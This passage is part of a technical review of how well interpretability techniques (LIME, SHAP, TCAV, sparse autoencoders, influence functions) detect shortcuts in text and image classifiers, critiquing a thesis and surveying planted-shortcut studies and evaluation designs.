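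| Sparse autoencoders | Highlight important tokens, reveal structural relations and support visualisation | High computing cost; hard to scale | Most effective for interpretable results, despite their complexity |

Nobody had planted a shortcut in either classifier, so Marmello had to judge success by eye. This favours techniques whose results look familiar to a programmer. A feature for "def" is easy to recognise, but "def" is good evidence that code is Python or Ruby, so finding it doesn't show that a technique can find a shortcut.

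The case against LIME and SHAP depends mainly on how Marmello averaged their scores. He set no minimum count, and he argues in a footnote that removing rare words wouldn't help because they often influence the prediction. Rare words may influence predictions for single texts, but that doesn't make them useful in a global list. Every ordinary Go function contains "func". If all 60 Go examples contain it, its average SHAP score of 0.23 adds up to 13.8, compared with 0.27 for "funcMap" if that name occurs once. Requiring a word to appear in at least 20 texts would probably put "func", "def" and "end" at the top of the lists for Go, Python and Ruby. The first two are among the keywords he credits the autoencoders with finding.

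The autoencoders also had more chances to succeed. Each layer has 48,384 features across all six widths, and he tried several filters before one gave readable results, but he used only one statistic for LIME and SHAP. The units in the lists also differ. Many LIME and SHAP entries are whole names like "StrokeStringAt", which hardly ever recur, while the autoencoders work on tokens, and a tokenizer builds rare names from common pieces.

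The concept sets used for TCAV were unsuitable because they consisted of short fragments, such as a single comment or an IP address, and those for the web classifier had only about 50 examples each. If a ten-token comment is padded to 512 tokens, padding fills 98% of the positions, so the CAV may separate short texts from long ones. The linear classifier also has 512 × 768 = 393,216 weights, enough to separate almost any two sets of a few hundred texts perfectly, whether or not they differ in a meaningful way.

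The token check was also the wrong way to find out what the CAV stands for. A token's score shows whether moving its activation towards the concept would raise the class score, not whether the token expresses the concept. If the classifier ignores comments, words inside comments should score about zero even with a perfect CAV. Marmello could have multiplied the CAV by the activations themselves instead.

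The removal test has a similar problem, because it deleted words without switching off the features. Deleting "end" and "def" would change predictions for Ruby regardless of which technique had suggested them. LIME and SHAP had already flagged both words, but Marmello didn't run the same test on their lists. Marmello also didn't match the random tokens for frequency, although some keywords occur in most functions.

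LIME and SHAP can find words that decide individual predictions, as deleting "filename" confirmed, but their plain averages are a poor global summary when rare words dominate. TCAV fails with short fragments and these ways of handling length, but Nejadgholi and colleagues got useful results from whole tweets and the summary marker, so this doesn't rule it out for text in general. Autoencoders can group keywords into readable features, but the experiments don't establish that they are better than LIME or SHAP at finding shortcuts or describing global behaviour.

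### Other comparisons on shared models

Some recent studies cover parts of the same question more rigorously. Xie and Al-Moubayed combined two of the families rather than comparing them. They trained small classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the features of a GPT-2 autoencoder, then scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input. To check the scores, they increased one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" changed.

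For the nonlinear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80. They correlated with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28, and didn't reliably predict the effects' direction. Two methods can agree because they make similar assumptions, so deleting the word "filename" was better evidence for the Torino thesis than SHAP's agreement with LIME, which the thesis treats as confirmation.

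Averaging SHAP scores across sentences made them worse at predicting the direction of a feature's effect. For the linear classifier, among features active in a sentence, that sentence's SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of the effect, while global averages had a correlation of −0.31. The study doesn't prove that SHAP itself caused the poor match. Its scores are exact for a linear classifier, but they describe the small classifier, while the interventions measured GPT-2's output, and the two models may use the features differently.

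*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) compared autoencoder features with simpler classifiers, similar to the one behind a CAV, trained on a language model's activations. It tested both on 113 datasets, including cases with little data, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or a shift between training and test data, and found that the simpler classifiers could provide many of the same insights. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) summarises the evidence as showing that autoencoders show promise when data are scarce or corrupted, especially if the shortcut is simple, but often fail on data unlike the training set.

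*ConSim* (2025) compares autoencoders with other ways of extracting concepts, including independent component analysis and raw neurons. *ConSim* uses a language model as the reader, according to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). The reader sees texts and the classifier's predictions, with or without concept explanations, then predicts the classifier's output on new texts. Such readers "can bypass explanations", according to the later paper's subtitle. For example, a language model could predict a sentiment classifier's labels just by judging the reviews itself. *ConSim* therefore includes two baselines without explanations.

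These studies all compare explanations, but an auditor also needs to know how useful the suspected shortcuts are in practice. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on a BERT toxicity classifier by varying only the method that proposed the shortcuts. For each method, they used the suspected shortcuts to build balanced groups of comments, retrained the classifier's output layer on those comments, and measured accuracy on the worst-performing of 16 groups.

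| Source of the suspected shortcuts | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No correction | 59.0% |
| Ten words most associated with a label | 64.8% |
| Associated words that also passed statistical checks | 68.2% |
| Patterns proposed by a language model, without checks | 65.1% |
| *UNMASK*, with patterns and checks | 71.8% |

The ten associated words were all insults and named none of the eight identity groups labelled in the data, while *UNMASK* found six. But the ranking depended on the correction method. When the classifier was trained alongside a small model of the shortcuts, the word list reached 69.3% and *UNMASK* 66.0%. A comparison of techniques should therefore use more than one measure of success.

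### What each technique costs

Marmello reports that training the autoencoders took several days and analysing one feature took several minutes. At three minutes each, analysing all 3,072 features of a medium-sized autoencoder would take over six days. He gives no times for LIME, SHAP or TCAV, so the thesis can't show how much longer an autoencoder takes.

Suppose an auditor wants to explain 10,000 reviews of 200 tokens each. A gradient needs a forward and a backward pass, which together take about as much compute as three ordinary runs of the classifier.

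| Technique | Approximate cost in ordinary runs |
|---|---|
| Word counts against predictions | 10,000 |
| Gradient norm | 30,000 |
| TCAV, one concept and 500 random sets of 50 texts | 55,000 |
| Integrated gradients with 100 steps | 3 million |
| LIME with 1,000 copies | 10 million |
| SHAP with a balanced tree and no limit on runs | up to about 400 million |

TCAV takes little compute because it can reuse the reviews' gradients for each further CAV in the same layer, though it needs activations for that CAV's examples. SHAP users normally limit the number of runs.

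An autoencoder doesn't fit into the table because most of its computation happens before the first explanation. Training can be quick. ClassifSAE took 14 minutes for a news classifier, while Marmello's training took days because it covered 55 autoencoders with 200 passes over the data each. Once trained, an encoder with 6,144 features adds only about 5% to the computation needed to run BERT on a text. LIME is therefore likely to need less computation for a few dozen texts, and an autoencoder less for a whole dataset. Naming and reading the features takes additional work.

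### A fair comparison

A fair test would use the same dataset and model design throughout, with planted shortcuts at three levels of abstraction. Film reviews would work:

| Level | Cue that goes with positive labels | Check that the classifier learned it |
|---|---|---|
| Word | One actor's name | Swap the name for another actor's |
| Category | Any city name | Swap in cities that never occurred in training, and compare with other new words |
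| Style | Formal language | Compare formal and casual versions of the same review |

Each cue should appear at several strengths. The image test in *Hide and Seek*, for example, raised the share of examples with the shortcut from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Several training runs at each strength would show whether a result depends on chance variation in training the classifier or autoencoder.

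Each classifier needs a control model trained on texts in which the cue has no connection to the label. A classifier may also fail to learn a planted cue. In an audio study, Bolaños and colleagues counted a shortcut as learned only if the model did significantly better on test clips that contained it. If it didn't, they scored the explanation as they would for a control model. The same rule would work for text.

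People should then read the results without knowing whether the experimenters planted a cue, or which one. Each reader gets the output of one technique for one classifier and has an hour to write down up to three suspected shortcuts or "none". Kerrigan and colleagues gave users of their autoencoder tool practice questions before the timed part, which is sensible for every technique. A judge who doesn't know which technique produced an answer decides whether it matches the planted cue.

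TCAV needs special treatment because someone has to choose the concepts. If the experimenters supply the concept "formal language", they give away the answer. The reader should choose the concepts instead, and her hour should include the time to collect examples. She may use a language model to write the examples, but the experimenters should record its cost.

Two more groups of readers provide baselines. One gets only word counts, and the other gets only reviews with the classifier's predictions. If readers with a SHAP summary find no more shortcuts than readers with word counts, SHAP wasn't worth the extra effort in that setting. The SHAP summary should use the same minimum count as the other lists.

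A reader may name a shortcut that nobody planted. For example, even a control model trained on IMDB reviews may rely on ratings like "7/10". The experimenters therefore shouldn't count every unexpected answer as a false alarm. They should edit the suspected cue in a set of reviews and count a false alarm only if the predictions don't change.

The comparison needs more readers than a typical pilot study has. If one technique leads readers to the right answer 70% of the time and another 40%, about 40 sessions per technique give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level. Five conditions (attribution, TCAV, autoencoders, word counts and predictions alone) therefore need about 200 sessions, plus more on control models. Forty people could do five sessions each, each time with a different technique and classifier.

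For each technique, the experimenters should report the share of planted shortcuts found at each level, the number of false alarms, the computing time and the time people spent preparing the material. Computing time should include time spent on failed settings and discarded autoencoders, because an auditor would have to spend that time too.

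## Searching for a shortcut nobody has named

An auditor who suspects that a classifier relies on the name "Spielberg" can quickly test this by swapping the name in 300 reviews. If the auditor has no particular cue in mind, they have to come across it in an explanation, recognise that it shouldn't matter, and avoid being misled by everything else the technique highlights.

Even finding a review that contains the cue is hard. If the cue is as rare as the actors' names that misled GPT-2, which appear in 0.3% of reviews, a random sample of 50 reviews has only a 14% chance of containing it. The auditor would need about 1,000 reviews for a 95% chance. When she does see a high score for "Freeman", she may decide that it makes sense because good actors make good films, and not investigate further.

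False alarms also matter more in a search. Suppose a test detects 90% of real shortcuts and wrongly flags 10% of harmless cues. If the auditor tests one cue that she already thinks has a 50% chance of being a shortcut, a positive result is right 90% of the time. If she tests 100 candidates, of which five are real shortcuts, she can expect about 14 positive results, nine or ten of them wrong.

### Planted signals in X-rays and dog photos

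The best-known study of this problem used images. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict bone age from hand X-rays, arthritis from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photos. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to the training images of a single class.

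To check that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured what percentage it then assigned to the affected class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if this figure was above 85%, and as a control model if, for every signal and class, it was below 10%.

They then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known-signal detection.** The image contains the signal and the network relies on it. The measure is how closely the explanation matches an ideal one that highlights only the signal, so a high value is good.
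- **Cause for concern.** The image doesn't contain the signal. The measure is how similar the explanations from the relying network and the control model are. A high value is bad, because an auditor who sees only such images gets no warning.
- **False alarm.** The image contains the signal, and the measure again compares explanations from the two networks. A high value is bad, because the control model looks as if it used the signal. A variant compares the control model's explanation with the ideal one.

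For attribution, the similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for bone age. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network.

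| Method | Known signal, blur | Known signal, tag | Control model against the ideal, tag | Cause for concern, tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

All four methods highlighted the visible tag but failed on the blur. They also highlighted the tag in control models that did not use it. Guided backpropagation has the best score for the known tag, but this exceeds its false-alarm score by 0.20, about the same as the 0.21 difference for integrated gradients. The difference for the plain gradient is only 0.09.

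Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, found the same fault in guided backpropagation on chest X-rays. The method highlighted planted marks to a similar degree whether or not the classifier relied on them. SHAP did best among the methods for explaining an existing classifier, although it performed poorly on thin bright lines. Sun and colleagues conclude that SHAP is suitable for finding false reliance, but they had to know where the planted mark was to score it, because they measured how much of the mark fell within the top 10% of pixels.

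The cause-for-concern results are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the attribution methods do not reveal an unknown tag. But on their scale, values of 0.35 to 0.39 mean the two networks' explanations were only weakly similar. Two control models trained from different random seeds might differ just as much, and without that comparison the values don't show whether the tag affected the explanations.

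TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers included them among the tested concepts, but it missed the blur even when they included it. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the scores did not differ significantly between models that relied on a shortcut and control models. TCAV gave no false alarms in these tests. In the later skin-lesion test of ICON, however, TCAV scores stayed high for a control model when the planted lens and melanoma often occurred together, so the absence of false alarms may depend on the test images.

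The third technique ranks training examples by their influence on a prediction. For an X-ray with the tag, the top-ranked examples included more tagged images when the network relied on the tag. This helps only an auditor who happens to pick a tagged X-ray and notices what the training images have in common. She may also wrongly conclude that the network is sound, because the top examples mostly share the X-ray's class, as she would expect from a sound network.

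Discovering concepts automatically did not solve the problem either. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into segments and treats each segment as a possible concept. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### A program that reads the explanations

People may miss a signal that is present in an explanation. Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, therefore replaced the human reader with a second classifier:

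1. Train 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without it.
2. Use 70 networks from each group to produce explanations, and train the second classifier to tell which group an explanation came from.
3. Test it on explanations from the remaining 60 networks. Its accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score.

A score of 0.5 means that the second classifier is guessing. The idea comes from information theory. If it learns perfectly, its average loss in bits is

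loss = 1 − *D*(*P*, *Q*),

where *P* and *Q* are the distributions of explanations from the two groups and *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. In practice the second classifier was rarely good enough for this to hold, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

They used two sets of simple synthetic images, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a stripe or random noise in them. The table lists the dSprites score first and the 3dshapes score second.

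| Planted signal | Integrated gradients | Influential training examples | Extracted concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.89 / 0.68 | 0.72 / 0.60 |
| Stripe | 0.83 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.72 |
| Noise | 0.72 / 0.99 | 0.80 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.57 |

Every score is above chance, but the best technique depends on the dataset. The most surprising result comes from 3dshapes images that neither contained the signal nor belonged to the affected class. A person sees nothing unusual in their heatmaps, yet the second classifier used them to identify the type of network with at least 98% accuracy.

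This partly contradicts the conclusion of Adebayo and colleagues and also exposes a problem with their measures. In a check with artificial explanations, heatmaps of pure noise got an EDS of 0.51, as they should. But they scored 0.965 for known-signal detection, almost as high as the 1.000 for an ideal heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between random images, so the two groups probably calculated similarity differently. Scores therefore need to be compared with a random baseline calculated in the same way.

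A high EDS doesn't mean that the technique can find an unknown shortcut. The second classifier learned from 70 networks with the same planted signal, a collection an auditor doesn't have. The classifier may also have detected side effects of training on altered images, such as smoother gradients. A more realistic test would train it on explanations from networks that rely on squares or stripes, then check whether it recognises a network that relies on noise.

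### What carries over to text

The scores from X-rays don't transfer to text. Even among text classifiers, the gradient norm works much better on BERT than on an LSTM, so a ranking from X-rays is little help in predicting the ranking on either. The difference between the tag and the blur is more useful. A tag occupies one place in the image, as a name does in a review, while blur affects the whole background, as formality affects a whole text. Attribution should therefore have more trouble with formality than with a name. This fits what is known about text but still needs a direct test.

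A cue made of ordinary words, such as a director's name in a film review, may also be harder to recognise than a hospital tag, because the name belongs in the review while the tag is visibly not part of the hand. Adebayo and colleagues note that deciding whether a signal is spurious ultimately takes knowledge of the subject.

All three measures have a version for text. On texts with a planted cue, precision at *k* measures known-signal detection for the model that relies on the cue and false alarms for the control model. A precision of 0.95 for the first model is weak evidence that the technique detects reliance on the cue if precision for the control model is 0.80.

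To measure cause for concern, the experimenter explains texts without the cue and correlates the token scores from the model that relies on the cue with those from a control model. She compares this with the correlation between two control models trained with different seeds. If the first correlation is 0.60 and the second is 0.62, the explanations give almost no warning of the shortcut. If the first is 0.60 and the second is 0.90, the shortcut has changed how the classifier treats ordinary texts, and she then needs to test whether a person can see the change.

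### Flagging unusual reliance on text

Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, describe a search that doesn't require the auditor to name a cue. Their method, published in August 2026, applies to classifiers that read an image and a text together. It looks for predictions that depend on one of the two to an unusual extent:

1. Edit the image and the text until the predicted class changes.
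2. Run the classifier on all four combinations of original and edited inputs, and record the log-odds *v* of the original class.
3. Calculate the contribution of the text, *v*(original text, edited image) − *v*(both edited), and the contribution of the image in the same way. Whatever these two leave unexplained is their joint effect.
4. Compare the three contributions with those for a set of reference inputs, and flag the most unusual ones.

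For example, suppose the log-odds are 3 for the original pair, 2.5 with only the text restored, −0.5 with only the image restored, and −1 with both edited. The text contributes 3.5, the image 0.5, and the joint effect is 0. The text accounts for 87.5% of the total change of 4, which is suspicious if it usually accounts for 40%.

In the test with a text shortcut, the classifier had to recognise a digit from a picture and a short record. In 2% of the inputs, a line starting with "Site:" revealed the label. Hasić and colleagues evaluated the method on inputs where this line contradicted the other evidence and the classifier followed the line.

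| Threshold | Text shortcuts flagged | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 61.9% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 73.8% | 0% |
| 0.20 | 81.0% | 4.4% |

These percentages come from very few inputs. Each group started with 15, and the figures for text shortcuts match 26, 31 and 34 out of 42, which would be 14 inputs explained with three random seeds each. Even with no false alarms on 15 inputs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The threshold of 0.10 is meant to flag roughly the most unusual tenth of the 200 reference inputs. Only 8 of these contained a shortcut, so some ordinary inputs must fall below the threshold too.

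The edits located the "Site:" line exactly, so the auditor would know what to test next. The flagging was no better than with InterSHAP, an existing method that also separates the contributions of image and text. The two methods' AUROC values were 0.987 and 0.985. Each input took 45 to 71 seconds, so 10,000 inputs would take five to eight days on one graphics processor.

A text-only classifier has no second kind of input to compare. The closest equivalent is a classifier that takes two separate texts, such as a premise and a hypothesis or a headline and an article. An unusually large contribution from the hypothesis could reveal a cue like "never". Hasić and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that common shortcuts can look typical. For example, if a classifier ignores most premises, a case where it ignores the premise will not look unusual.

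### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

Sparse autoencoders seem well suited to finding unknown shortcuts because they produce a list of features without anyone having to specify what to look for. But two large evaluations in 2025 made researchers doubt the method's value, and Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team responded by giving it lower priority.

One of the evaluations, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, included tasks such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player and whether a tweet is happy. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) report in *Position* that simple classifiers, or probes, did no better with an autoencoder's features than with the language model's own activations, even when data were scarce. In the other evaluation, Wu and others tried to detect 500 concepts, and four simpler methods, including asking a language model, beat the autoencoder.

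Peng and colleagues accept these results but argue that the evaluations tested the wrong task. In both, the researchers specified the concept in advance. An auditor who already suspects formal language can collect examples and train a probe, so she doesn't need an autoencoder. If she doesn't have a particular concept in mind, she can't collect examples for a probe, but the autoencoder can still give her a list of candidate concepts. She can then pick the ones that correlate with the classifier's mistakes.

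They also offer an explanation for the negative results. The features are calculated from the activations, so they can't contain information that the activations lack, and the imperfect reconstruction shows that some is lost. This explains why a probe on the activations could do better with plenty of data, but not why the features failed to help when data were scarce. If the features matched the concepts people care about, they should have had an advantage there, because a few meaningful features might be easier to learn from than thousands of mixed numbers.

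The distinction between known and unknown concepts is sound, but it also changes which methods autoencoders should be compared with. In a search, the alternatives are word counts, the frequent phrases that *DISCO* tests, and the patterns that a language model proposes in *UNMASK*, all of which produce candidates that the auditor didn't name. The case for autoencoders therefore depends on whether they find shortcuts that these simpler methods miss, which the comparisons with probes don't test.

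### HypotheSAEs and the step from datasets to classifiers

The main evidence that Peng and colleagues give for discovery in text is HypotheSAEs, a method from 2025 by Movva and others. (Movva is also an author of the position paper.) *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026), which extends the method, describes its three steps:

1. Convert each text into a vector with an embedding model, and use a sparse autoencoder to turn the vector into features.
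2. Select the features that best predict a target, for example with Lasso.
3. Show a language model texts that strongly activate a selected feature and texts that don't activate it, and ask what distinguishes them.

The targets in the original work included reader engagement with headlines and the speaker's party in congressional speeches. The autoencoders learned concepts such as "protests or actions of dissent" in headlines and criticism of inaction in speeches. One speech feature represented a person named Katie or Kathryn, so the method can find narrow cues as well as broad themes.

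HypotheSAEs describes datasets, though, not classifiers. A finding that headlines about protest attract clicks is about readers, not about what a classifier has learned. An auditor could adapt the method by using the classifier's predictions as the target. The selected features would then be properties of texts that correlate with the predicted label. As with word counts, she would have to edit the texts to confirm that the classifier relies on those properties.

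For this purpose, the 2026 extension may be more useful than the original. It selects features that predict the target after controlling for variables the researcher specifies, which could include the true label. Suppose a classifier wrongly labels 10% of all negative reviews positive, but 40% of those that activate a feature for Spielberg. That feature still predicts the output among reviews with the same true label, while most features for plain praise should lose much of their predictive power. Some praise features will still be selected, because negative reviews that contain praise are harder to classify.

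A long list of features also produces matches by chance. With 6,144 features, about 307 would pass a test at the 5% level even if none were related to the target. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) therefore recommends combining a large-scale search for concepts with formal tests designed for many hypotheses. A simple version is to select features on half the texts and test only those on the other half. The auditor should also repeat the search with several autoencoders, since those trained with different seeds often learn different features, a problem that *FaithfulSAE* (2025) also raises.

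The 2026 evidence for and against autoencoders is still indirect. The extension of HypotheSAEs supports using them for discovery in datasets, but tests with partly random autoencoders and Chanin's study of SCR cast doubt on the usual measures of their quality. None of these studies planted an unnamed shortcut in a text classifier and compared how often autoencoders, word counts and language models find it.

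### Tracing a prediction back to training examples

Another way to find an unnamed shortcut is to look at where the classifier learned it. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test text *t* would change if a training text *i* counted for slightly more:

*I*(*t*, *i*) = −∇ℓ(*t*) · *H*⁻¹ ∇ℓ(*i*).

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the classifier's weights, and *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. In a model with a single weight, gradients of 2 and 3 and an *H* of 6 give −2 × 3 / 6 = −1. The negative sign means giving the training text more weight would reduce the loss on the test text.

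For a large network, this calculation takes a lot of compute and can be inaccurate. An alternative that needs less compute is to find the training texts whose activations are closest to those of the test text. Either way, the auditor gets a list of whole texts and has to guess what makes them influential.

Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, addressed this by scoring the tokens inside the influential training texts. One version takes the gradient of *I* with respect to the token vectors of the training text. It then finds the highest-scoring token in each text among the most and least influential 10%, and counts which of these tokens occur most often. Another version trains a small word-based classifier to separate the most influential texts from the least influential and reports the words with the largest weights.

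They tested these methods with BERT on 100 IMDB reviews that each contained a numerical rating. Inverting the rating, for example from 1 to 9, changed 34% of the predicted labels, so the classifier relied on the rating. The table shows how often a number from 1 to 10 was among the top five tokens.

| Method | Reviews with a number in the top five |
|---|---|
| Random tokens | 1.7% |
| Gradient on the review | 64% |
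| Integrated gradients on the review | 78% |
| Influential training texts, all tokens weighted equally | 0% |
| Influential training texts with gradients | 98% |
| Similar training texts with gradients | 84% |
| Similar training texts with a word-based classifier | 99% |
| Influential training texts with a word-based classifier | 48% |

The best combinations did better than either of their component methods, but the results varied too much for combining methods to guarantee success. The test also had no control model, so it can't show how often the methods would highlight ratings in a classifier that ignores them. Every review contained the shortcut, so the test skipped the hardest part of the search, which is finding texts that contain it. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a good set of test texts.

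Looking at training texts is particularly useful for finding a word-overlap shortcut. In HANS, every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, so highlighting words in a test pair can't distinguish overlapping words from others, whereas training pairs contain both kinds. For HANS pairs that the classifier wrongly labelled as entailment, the top token in the retrieved training pair occurred in both sentences 72% to 81% of the time when the program retrieved pairs by similarity, and 38% to 40% when it used influence scores. The figure for random tokens was 17%.

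The researchers also found previously unreported patterns. In a classifier for offensive tweets, the combined method identified tokens including "@", "!" and "you". Masking "you" changed 13.6% of the predicted labels in tweets that contained it, and masking "!" changed 7.6%, compared with 1.8% for random tokens. The method also listed "white" and "trash", which may together be a legitimate sign of abuse.

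A second example involved the form of a question rather than a particular word. For a classifier that answers yes/no questions about a passage, the influential training questions often had the same form as the test question, such as "Is X the same as Y?" Rewording such questions without changing their meaning should have left every answer the same, but 10% changed. Asking whether X is different from Y should have changed every answer, but only 23% changed. The classifier was clearly not following the meaning of the question, but the form wasn't tied to one particular answer, so this isn't a shortcut in the usual sense.

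### Whether people find the fault

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether their method helps people, in one of the few such experiments on text classifiers. They planted three kinds of word in IMDB reviews: neutral adjectives, common first names, and pronouns whose gender matched the label. Nine graduate students in language processing and machine learning each did three tasks, with a different technique and a different kind of word each time. In each task, they saw explanations for ten reviews the classifier had misclassified and could test the classifier on their own texts.

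| Explanation | Planted words identified | Texts tried | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training texts | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 minutes |
| Integrated gradients on the review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 minutes |
| Influential training texts with gradients | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 minutes |

Unmarked training texts were almost useless, and most students gave up on them early. Marking the tokens made the texts much more useful. The combined method's advantage over integrated gradients is less certain, because each technique had only nine sessions and the students who used the combined method also tried more texts of their own.

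The task was easier than a real search. The researchers told the students that the cue was the presence or absence of specific words, and the students saw only misclassified reviews. Every classifier also had a shortcut, so the experiment can't show how often the students would have reported one in a clean classifier. No group saw just the reviews and predictions, so it is unknown how much the explanations helped beyond plain reading.

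A larger experiment with images included both of these comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half of the participants had trained a machine learning model, and only some knew about the possible planted signals. The table shows the median ratings.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Relying model, not told | Relying model, told |
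|---|---|---|---|
| None, predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no technique worked for people who didn't know about the signals, because none led them to reject the faulty model. But SmoothGrad and TCAV seem to have raised some doubt, since they lowered the median from 4 to 3 for the faulty model and left it at 4 for the clean one. Influential training images made people equally doubtful about both models. When the researchers told people what to look for, only TCAV led them to reject the faulty model.

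For autoencoders on text, the nearest equivalent is the SAEfarer pilot, which had no planted shortcut.
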